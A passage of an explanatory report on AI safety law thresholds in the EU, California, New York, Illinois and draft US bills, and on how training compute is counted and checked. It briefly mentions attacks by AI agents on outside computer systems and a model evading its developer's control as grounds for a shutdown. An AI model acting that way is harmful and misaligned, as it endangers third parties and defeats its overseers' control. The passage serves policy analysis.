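Legislators arrived at the $500 million revenue threshold in two steps. A committee first added a $100 million threshold to the existing compute test to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, the bill's author responded to further opposition by raising the figure to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The figure seems to reflect negotiation more than an estimate of which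 companies can afford a safety framework. Legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may call for more legislation.

Using the previous year's revenue also delays changes in a company's duties. A company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028, even if it releases one of the world's most capable models in the spring of 2027. A company whose revenue has fallen below the threshold keeps the heavier duties for up to a year.

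### How New York and Illinois differ

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the cost of compute to decide which developers were covered. It also included models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its output. Mondaq reports that Hochul secured an agreement to replace the cost test with a $500 million revenue threshold, to match California. The legislature then overhauled the act in 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely mirroring the California and New York laws.

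The match appears to be deliberate. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats the three laws as a coordinated set with shared scope and definitions. Mondaq reads the laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based. The remaining differences are in what a covered company has to do.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
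|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Large developers need a published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Main agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
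| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The largest difference is that Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or within 90 days of becoming large, whichever is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. According to National Law Review, the audit evaluates whether the company substantially complies and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

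From January 2027, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, which includes some details of their ownership, and to pay a fee. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. Officials will therefore have a list of the companies that accept they are covered. California's law requires no such statement, so outsiders have to infer whether a developer is covered from its revenue and estimates of its training compute.

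Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. CSIS lists the act as an exception to the usual protections, while both Mondaq articles describe a ban on retaliation. The act's overhaul may explain some of the disagreement, since accounts differ depending on which version they cover.

In all three states, the compute threshold alone triggers only inexpensive duties, which fits Heim and Koessler's advice on crude proxies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The laws are also meant to produce evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the design decisions California still has to make.

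### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

A federal law could replace much of this. In June 2026, House members released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes provisions that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and obtain a form of outside audit. The draft's frontier provisions led to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which six representatives from both parties introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the same day. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

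The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations as its lowest threshold. Everyone above it must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike in California, this tier also faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

The next two tiers depend on revenue and on "AI-related development expenditures", meaning spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. Under the bill, both totals cover the previous 36 months and are checked on the first day of each month. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. It must publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework.

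A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator would assess whether the company's precautions are adequate and report at least every six months. Assessing adequacy makes the third tier much more demanding, because a company could pass the lower tier's audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

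The spending test would sort some companies differently from the state laws. A research company that has trained a frontier model, has $20 million in annual revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would fall far below California's revenue line and need no framework. Under the federal bill, it would have $60 million in revenue over the period and count as large. A software group with $3 billion in annual revenue that has trained one frontier model but spent $600 million on AI in three years would be large in California but in the lowest tier under the federal bill.

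A company's spending on AI probably indicates how capable its models are better than its revenue does. But the bill requires a company to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to leave the lowest tier. A laboratory that had raised and spent $5 billion without selling anything would stay in that tier, although it could afford to write a safety framework.

The tiers would matter more because the bill would also limit state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets of a clause that would bar state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The software group could then lose its duty to publish a framework altogether. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days. This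 power would apply to all three tiers, whatever a company's size.

Other proposals use longer lists of measures. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes a company valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 AI employees, as well as revenue, research spending and the familiar 10^26 operations. The valuation and fundraising measures would cover a laboratory with no sales. They also change with investors' expectations, so a company could cross a threshold without changing anything it does.

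### Anthropic's draft and coverage by official decision

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing legislators its own bill, reportedly called the AEGIS Act. Its compute threshold is said to be 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. That figure is unconfirmed, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* does not give one. If the reported threshold is right, the bill would cover more models than any current American law but let the government intervene in fewer situations.

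Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The judge could do so only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Like that bill, the draft would override some state laws.

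The Trump administration's 2026 executive order on frontier models sets no numerical threshold. It created a voluntary scheme and, according to Mondaq, left the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers. An official can consider what a model does, including classified evidence of its hacking abilities, and can include a model trained with little compute. But developers cannot work out in advance whether their models will be covered, and outsiders cannot check the decision against a published threshold. These problems are tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be more serious if the decision brought audits and fines.

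The EU's power to designate models also relies on officials' judgement, but the Act lists the criteria and lets the developer ask for a reassessment. That judgement supplements a numerical threshold, so most developers can still predict whether the duties will apply to them.

### What California may change

After a series of attacks by AI agents on outside computer systems, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends mandatory state standards, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

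It is unclear whether this would change who is covered. The governor's office promised "baseline standards for all AI developers" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Taken literally, this would include companies far below both of SB 53's thresholds, but it could also mean all frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in revenue. The recommendations that CalMatters published don't change either threshold, and their shutdown proposal refers to developers of large AI systems. The press release's wording is weak evidence that the state intends to regulate every AI start-up.

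Under the report, however, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would gain the authority to cap the amount. Existing laws use compute only to decide which developers have duties. A cap would limit the activity itself, so an inaccurate measure could stop useful research or let dangerous research continue.

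None of these recommendations is law yet. The new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to work with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer.

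## How is training compute counted?

A developer can work out a model's training compute from its design or from the time the chips spent training it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both methods in an annex. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

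### From the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the usual formula:

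training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but this model would not make it a frontier developer in California.

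The formula counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. The examples also show that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. A model with 600 million parameters took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations because its developer used 36 trillion tokens, while a model six times larger took only 7.5 × 10^22 because its developer used 3.3 trillion.

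The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models instead have a "mixture of experts" design, in which a small routing component picks a few of the many groups of parameters for each token. The other parameters aren't used for that token, so the calculation should include only the active ones.

Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, instead of only those active for each token, can greatly overstate its training compute. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold. With all the parameters, it gives 9 × 10^25, which is 25 times too high and close to the California threshold. The Commission limits the formula to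 dense models. For other models, it offers a more general rule that multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. For a mixture of experts, this means counting only the active parameters.

### From the chips

The other method uses records of the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a share of their rated speed. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

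Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In one of its examples, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip and assumes 50% utilisation. At those values, the cluster performs about 4.9 × 10^18 operations per second and takes 84 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The training run would cross the EU threshold on day 24 and, if it continued, California's after about 234 days.

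Utilisation is the least certain number in this calculation. If the chips achieved only 40%, the same training run would take 105 days. A developer that trained for 84 days at 40% utilisation but assumed 50% would report 3.6 × 10^25 operations instead of the true 2.9 × 10^25. A developer that has both its chip records and its model's design can calculate the total both ways, and a large gap between the results would suggest a mistake in one of the calculations.

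The two methods can also legitimately give different totals because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. The chips do this work twice, but the Commission does not require developers to count the repetition.

Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, and an H100 is rated at roughly twice the speed for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach the threshold in about half the time on the same chips. A developer that estimates its compute from a chip's peak speed must use the speed for the number format it trained in, or the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

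### What counts as training

Developers usually train a model in stages. After the first large run, called pre-training, they fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53's total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The total includes both integer and floating-point operations. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage alone reaches the 10^26 threshold.

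The EU counts fewer kinds of compute toward its lower threshold than toward its higher one. To decide whether an ordinary model exceeds the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what developers should count and what they may leave out, and warns that the exclusions may change as the technology does.

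| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of parameters that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one | No |
| Training separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
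| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the best ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The Commission leaves out exploratory research because such research improves the model only through what people learn from it.

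In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt at a task takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes the usual six. The standard formula covers only the training, so a developer that used it alone would miss about a quarter of the operations. The Commission's examples do not include these attempts, but the general rule appears to cover them because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

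A model can gain capability in ways that the count leaves out, and distillation shows how far the rules address this. Suppose a company uses its 400-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a 30-billion-parameter model. Generating the text requires only forward passes and takes 8 × 10^24 operations. Training the small model on it takes another 1.8 × 10^24, bringing the total to 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold of 10^25.

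If the company had instead generated 11 trillion tokens and discarded the worst trillion, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, and the company would have to notify the Commission. In either case, the rule for synthetic data counts the compute used to generate the tokens but not the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model, which are the largest part of the large model's contribution to the small one.

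The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training begins, including training after release, as work on the same model. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning a few months later. The total would then be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the model in the systemic-risk class unless the company successfully contested the classification. Like the ban on splitting government contracts, the rule prevents a developer from avoiding a duty by dividing up the work.

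### How accurate the estimate must be

Developers make the first estimate before pre-training, so they can only predict the number of tokens and the utilisation. The Commission therefore accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. Developers must document their assumptions. If they notify the Commission, they must give the total to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it.

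With a 30% margin of error, the true total could fall on either side of the threshold whenever the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. An estimate of 9 × 10^24, for example, could mean a true total as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission tells developers whose first estimate is too low to trigger a notification to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute use. If a developer just above the threshold argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

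The margin matters little for a model at 3.6 × 10^25. It is also small compared with the errors from using the wrong formula, such as the 25-fold overestimate for the mixture-of-experts model.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies fine-tune models that someone else trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

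Suppose a software firm downloads a dense model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the firm's threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the whole model on 200 billion tokens of legal text would take 8.4 × 10^22 operations, or 1.3% of the original, so the firm would have no new duties. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original number, to exceed the threshold.

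The Commission chose a fraction because a fixed amount would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size. Training on the same 200 billion tokens would take nearly six times as much compute for a 400-billion-parameter model.

A firm that modifies a model using more than a third of the original model's training compute usually has limited duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the firm has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the firm has all the duties of that class.

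The original developer may not have published the model's training compute. If the modifying firm cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This substitute threshold can change a firm's duties. Suppose a firm trains the 400-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^24 operations. If the firm knows that the original training took 3.6 × 10^25, its modification is only 13% of that amount and brings no new duties. If the original developer has not disclosed the figure and the firm has no other way to know or estimate it, the firm exceeds the substitute threshold and takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

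It can also be hard to decide who made the modification, because many developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without giving them a copy. The Commission decides such cases individually, and says that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor.

California has no one-third test. Its law covers only companies that train a frontier model themselves, so a firm that adds a little fine-tuning to another company's model is probably not covered. This is open to some dispute because the compute total includes "material modifications".

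### Who can check the number?

The government relies on AI developers to report their own training compute, whereas it estimates a contract's value itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, the rescinded US executive order and the UK's voluntary testing scheme. It found that none had an independent technical way to check that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

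The technical documentation that developers keep must cover the computing resources they used. The Commission has the legal power to request this documentation, demand further information and evaluate a model itself. Sources date the Commission's first formal requests to either 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August 2026 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). According to Mondaq, the requests concerned safety, security and summaries of training data, so checking compute figures does not seem to have been a priority.

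California can fine large frontier developers for false or misleading statements (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025), but it doesn't require an outside audit. The Illinois audits will cover only companies that count as large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly puts its model at 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, would not be audited.

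Members of the public have even less information, because few developers of closed models released in 2026 publish a compute figure or the parameter and token counts needed to calculate one. Outsiders have to estimate these counts, and the uncertainties multiply. If an analyst knows only that a dense model has between 200 and 800 billion parameters and was trained on between 7.5 and 30 trillion tokens, the total could be anywhere from 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, to 1.4 × 10^26, which is above California's.

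California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to weigh certain factors when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists "external verifiability" among them, along with how complex it is to determine who is covered.

### What hardware could reveal

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated how close each was to practical use. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, because these companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. The 84-day training run in the earlier example would appear as about 20 million H100 hours. At full utilisation, those chips could perform at most 7.2 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit training, so the bill alone would be enough to establish that the run stayed below California's threshold. The bill would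 not be enough for 8-bit training, because the chips could then perform about twice as many operations, which is above the threshold.

Billing records, however, do not cover training in a developer's own data centres, and if a customer splits its training among several providers, none of them has the full total. Bills also do not separate training from the evaluations and failed experiments that the EU excludes from the count.

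Software can help to identify AI training from signals such as power draw and network traffic. In studies that Ansari cites, classifiers did this with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The customers in those studies were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who are. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but it cannot alone distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

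The most direct check would be a secure counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a developer that wants to cheat. A tamper-resistant version still needs research. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies began in January 2027, regulators could start relying on such counters sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

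## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

A regulator with an exact count from a tamper-resistant chip would still know only how much computation went into training a model. Laws use this figure because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether the link between compute and danger is strong enough to justify using compute to decide who must comply.

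The main case for compute thresholds is in Heim and Koessler and in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI. Lennart Heim co-wrote both works, so they don't provide independent support for each other. Hooker (2024) makes the fullest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Sara Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, a research group at Cohere, which builds language models. Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay.

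### What compute has going for it

The two papers in favour of compute thresholds list nearly the same advantages. Training compute correlates with capability. A developer can estimate it before training, so a duty to guard the model against theft can begin before the model exists. The amount of compute does not depend on the brand of chip, and a cloud company can help to check it without seeing the model's design.

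Training with a large amount of compute also costs too much for most small companies and universities, so a high threshold leaves most of them out. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million to develop. A much lower threshold would lose this advantage. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of their article.

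Apart from the correlation with capability, these advantages only make compute convenient to use, and other measures, such as a developer's electricity bill, share several of them. The case for compute therefore depends on how closely it tracks danger.

### From compute to danger

Researchers study the effect of compute by training models of different sizes and measuring each one's loss, its error when predicting text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, provided the number of parameters and the amount of data grow in the right proportion. These regularities are called scaling laws.

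According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because each of these relationships is imperfect.

Capability does not always rise as smoothly as loss falls. Scores for early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, stayed close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when they jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

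Hooker gives this weakness more weight. She argues that scaling laws have held up only for loss, and that researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has followed a fairly regular pattern across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. Nobody can therefore say which dangerous ability will appear at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and she found no government that had justified choosing either number. The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn made the same complaint in *Beyond FLOPs* after California's law took effect.

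How much risk a capable model poses depends partly on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. It also depends on safety training. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one has learned to refuse harmful requests. Heim and Koessler consider this acceptable because the threshold is only meant to select both models for inspection, which should then reveal the difference.

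This is also why they don't want compute to determine which safeguards a developer needs. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security during training, if the developer can drop them once tests show the model is harmless. They would keep compute out of most other AI rules. A biased hiring tool, for example, can do harm however little compute it took to train.

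The connection between compute and capability looks strongest within one family of models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training methods had little time to improve between them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as the trend predicted. These results suggest that compute makes a large difference to general ability when other things are equal, but they provide little evidence about hacking or biological weapons.

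### When a smaller training run wins

A regulator has to compare models from different companies and years, which differ in more than training compute. Hooker collected many cases of small models beating large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters.

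This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks. A small model can use more compute than a larger one if its developer trains it on more text, as the European Commission's examples show. These models were also not among the few that Heim and Koessler listed in 2024 as above 10^25. The comparisons show that data and training methods were improving quickly, but not that a model below the threshold had overtaken those above it.

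Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, accepted that small models sometimes outperform larger ones. It still defended compute thresholds, arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, which remained true until 2025.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

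Epoch AI attributes the result to reinforcement learning. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten, though the factor varies by benchmark. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same performance.

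GPT-5 was not the only case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

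Some models from Chinese companies took much less compute. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. The standard formula gives a similar figure for DeepSeek's model, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. This figure leaves out reinforcement learning, so the total that EU rules would count is higher.

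The table compares these estimates with the two main legal thresholds. The GPT-4 figure comes from Pistillo and colleagues' estimate that 10^26 is roughly five times the model's training compute. GPT-4.5 has a range because the sources above disagree.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
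| Most leading models, March 2023 to September 2025 | Less than 6 × 10^25 | Depends on the model | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 | About 3 × 10^24 in pre-training | Probably not | No |

On these estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the best models of the period. This matters less in practice because California's law classifies developers as well as models. Training GPT-4.5 would have made OpenAI a frontier developer, and a smaller successor would not have changed that. But the law requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model. If GPT-5 took less than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI could have released it without one even if the law had been in force. Compute seems to identify the leading American companies better than it identifies their best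 models.

The Chinese models are a harder case because the law does not cover a developer that never trains anything larger. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, but officials must notice the model first. The estimates show that a widely noticed model can fall below both thresholds, but they don't show whether these models are dangerous.

Epoch AI expected the gap between size and performance to be temporary. Developers had been able to increase reinforcement learning quickly because it made up such a small part of total training compute. By one estimate, they could scale it tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and any further tripling would then add a great deal to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said shortages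 of data and training tasks could prevent this. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders lack the figures to check the forecast.

### Capability gained after pre-training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much and companies that adapt a model may fine-tune it many times. Reinforcement learning has weakened the first reason. EU and California rules now count it, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more capability than one spent on pre-training. Two models with the same total can differ a good deal in capability, depending on how their developers divided the compute.

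Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this problem. They cited estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They suggested that regulators could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten. For example, if regulators worry about what today's methods can do with 10^26 operations, they would set the threshold at 10^25 to allow for better methods later. The lower threshold would also cover a larger number of harmless models.

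They also predicted that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. So far the prediction has held up reasonably well. OpenAI had increased compute about a hundredfold from each whole-numbered GPT model to the next, so a tenfold saving is worth about half a generation. That saving would still have used up the entire safety margin within about a year of their paper.

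Some gains in capability need no training. A model may solve a harder problem if it writes out more steps, or if the user asks it many times and keeps the best answer. A user can also give it access to a search tool or paste in whole books. Hooker points out that this material could include sensitive biological data that the model never saw in training. Ansari repeated the objection in 2026, when reasoning models were common.

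The standard reply is to test the model with these aids switched on. This helps with a model above the threshold but not with one below it. The results can also go out of date if someone later runs the same model for longer or gives it better tools.

Distillation creates a similar gap. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act addressed it by covering models distilled from a large one. Such a clause tracks the transfer of capability more closely than a compute threshold does, but it may also cover a small model that learned only to sort customer emails.

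Hooker objects more generally to treating risk as a property of one model. Many products pass work through several models in sequence, or let a model use tools and work with other models. Each model may be below the threshold even though the whole system can do much more than any one of them. She also complained that laws did not explain how to count FLOP. The Commission's 2025 guidelines now explain much of this for individual models, but less of it for systems built from several.

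Critics also expect the threshold to change how developers train models. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give companies a reason to save compute beyond its cost. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers would stop training just below the threshold and release a model that is more biased and makes more mistakes. They give no example of a developer doing this.

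If stopping training early makes a model worse, that partly supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute is hard to game. The model would be less useful to someone planning an attack, though perhaps also less reliable for ordinary users. It would be more serious if the threshold encouraged methods that achieve the same capability with less compute.

### Small models for biology

A model with narrow abilities can still be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead, it proposed tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. They also note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less compute than leading language models. Biological tools in general need about a hundredth of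 the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler.

One remedy is a lower threshold for biological models, and President Biden's executive order set one at 10^23 operations. By mid-2024 the protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten. Hooker wrote that these models did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones, which suggests that the threshold was too low.

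The threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences was also easy to avoid, because a developer could keep that data just under half of the total. Some existing models, such as Galactica-120B, could work with biological sequences without having trained mainly on them. Outsiders would find it hard to check what share of the training data was biological.

US investment policy still sets a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has prohibited certain American investments in Chinese AI companies if the AI system was trained using more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if it was trained primarily on biological sequences. The biological threshold is ten times lower than the general one, whereas in the executive order it was a thousand times lower. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who describe both rules, found little explanation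 of where the general thresholds came from either.

Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute is the right measure for biological AI tools. Researchers have not established scaling laws for most of these tools, and data quality seems to matter more. A threshold low enough to cover them could also cover a great many laboratories. Heim and Koessler think compute may work better for language models trained on large amounts of biological data.

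The main AI safety laws, in the EU and the states, cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised tool falls outside them whatever its training compute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest separate triggers for particular risks alongside one for general capability. That seems more promising than applying one compute scale to both kinds of model, but someone would still have to choose a measure for each risk.

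### Distance from the best models

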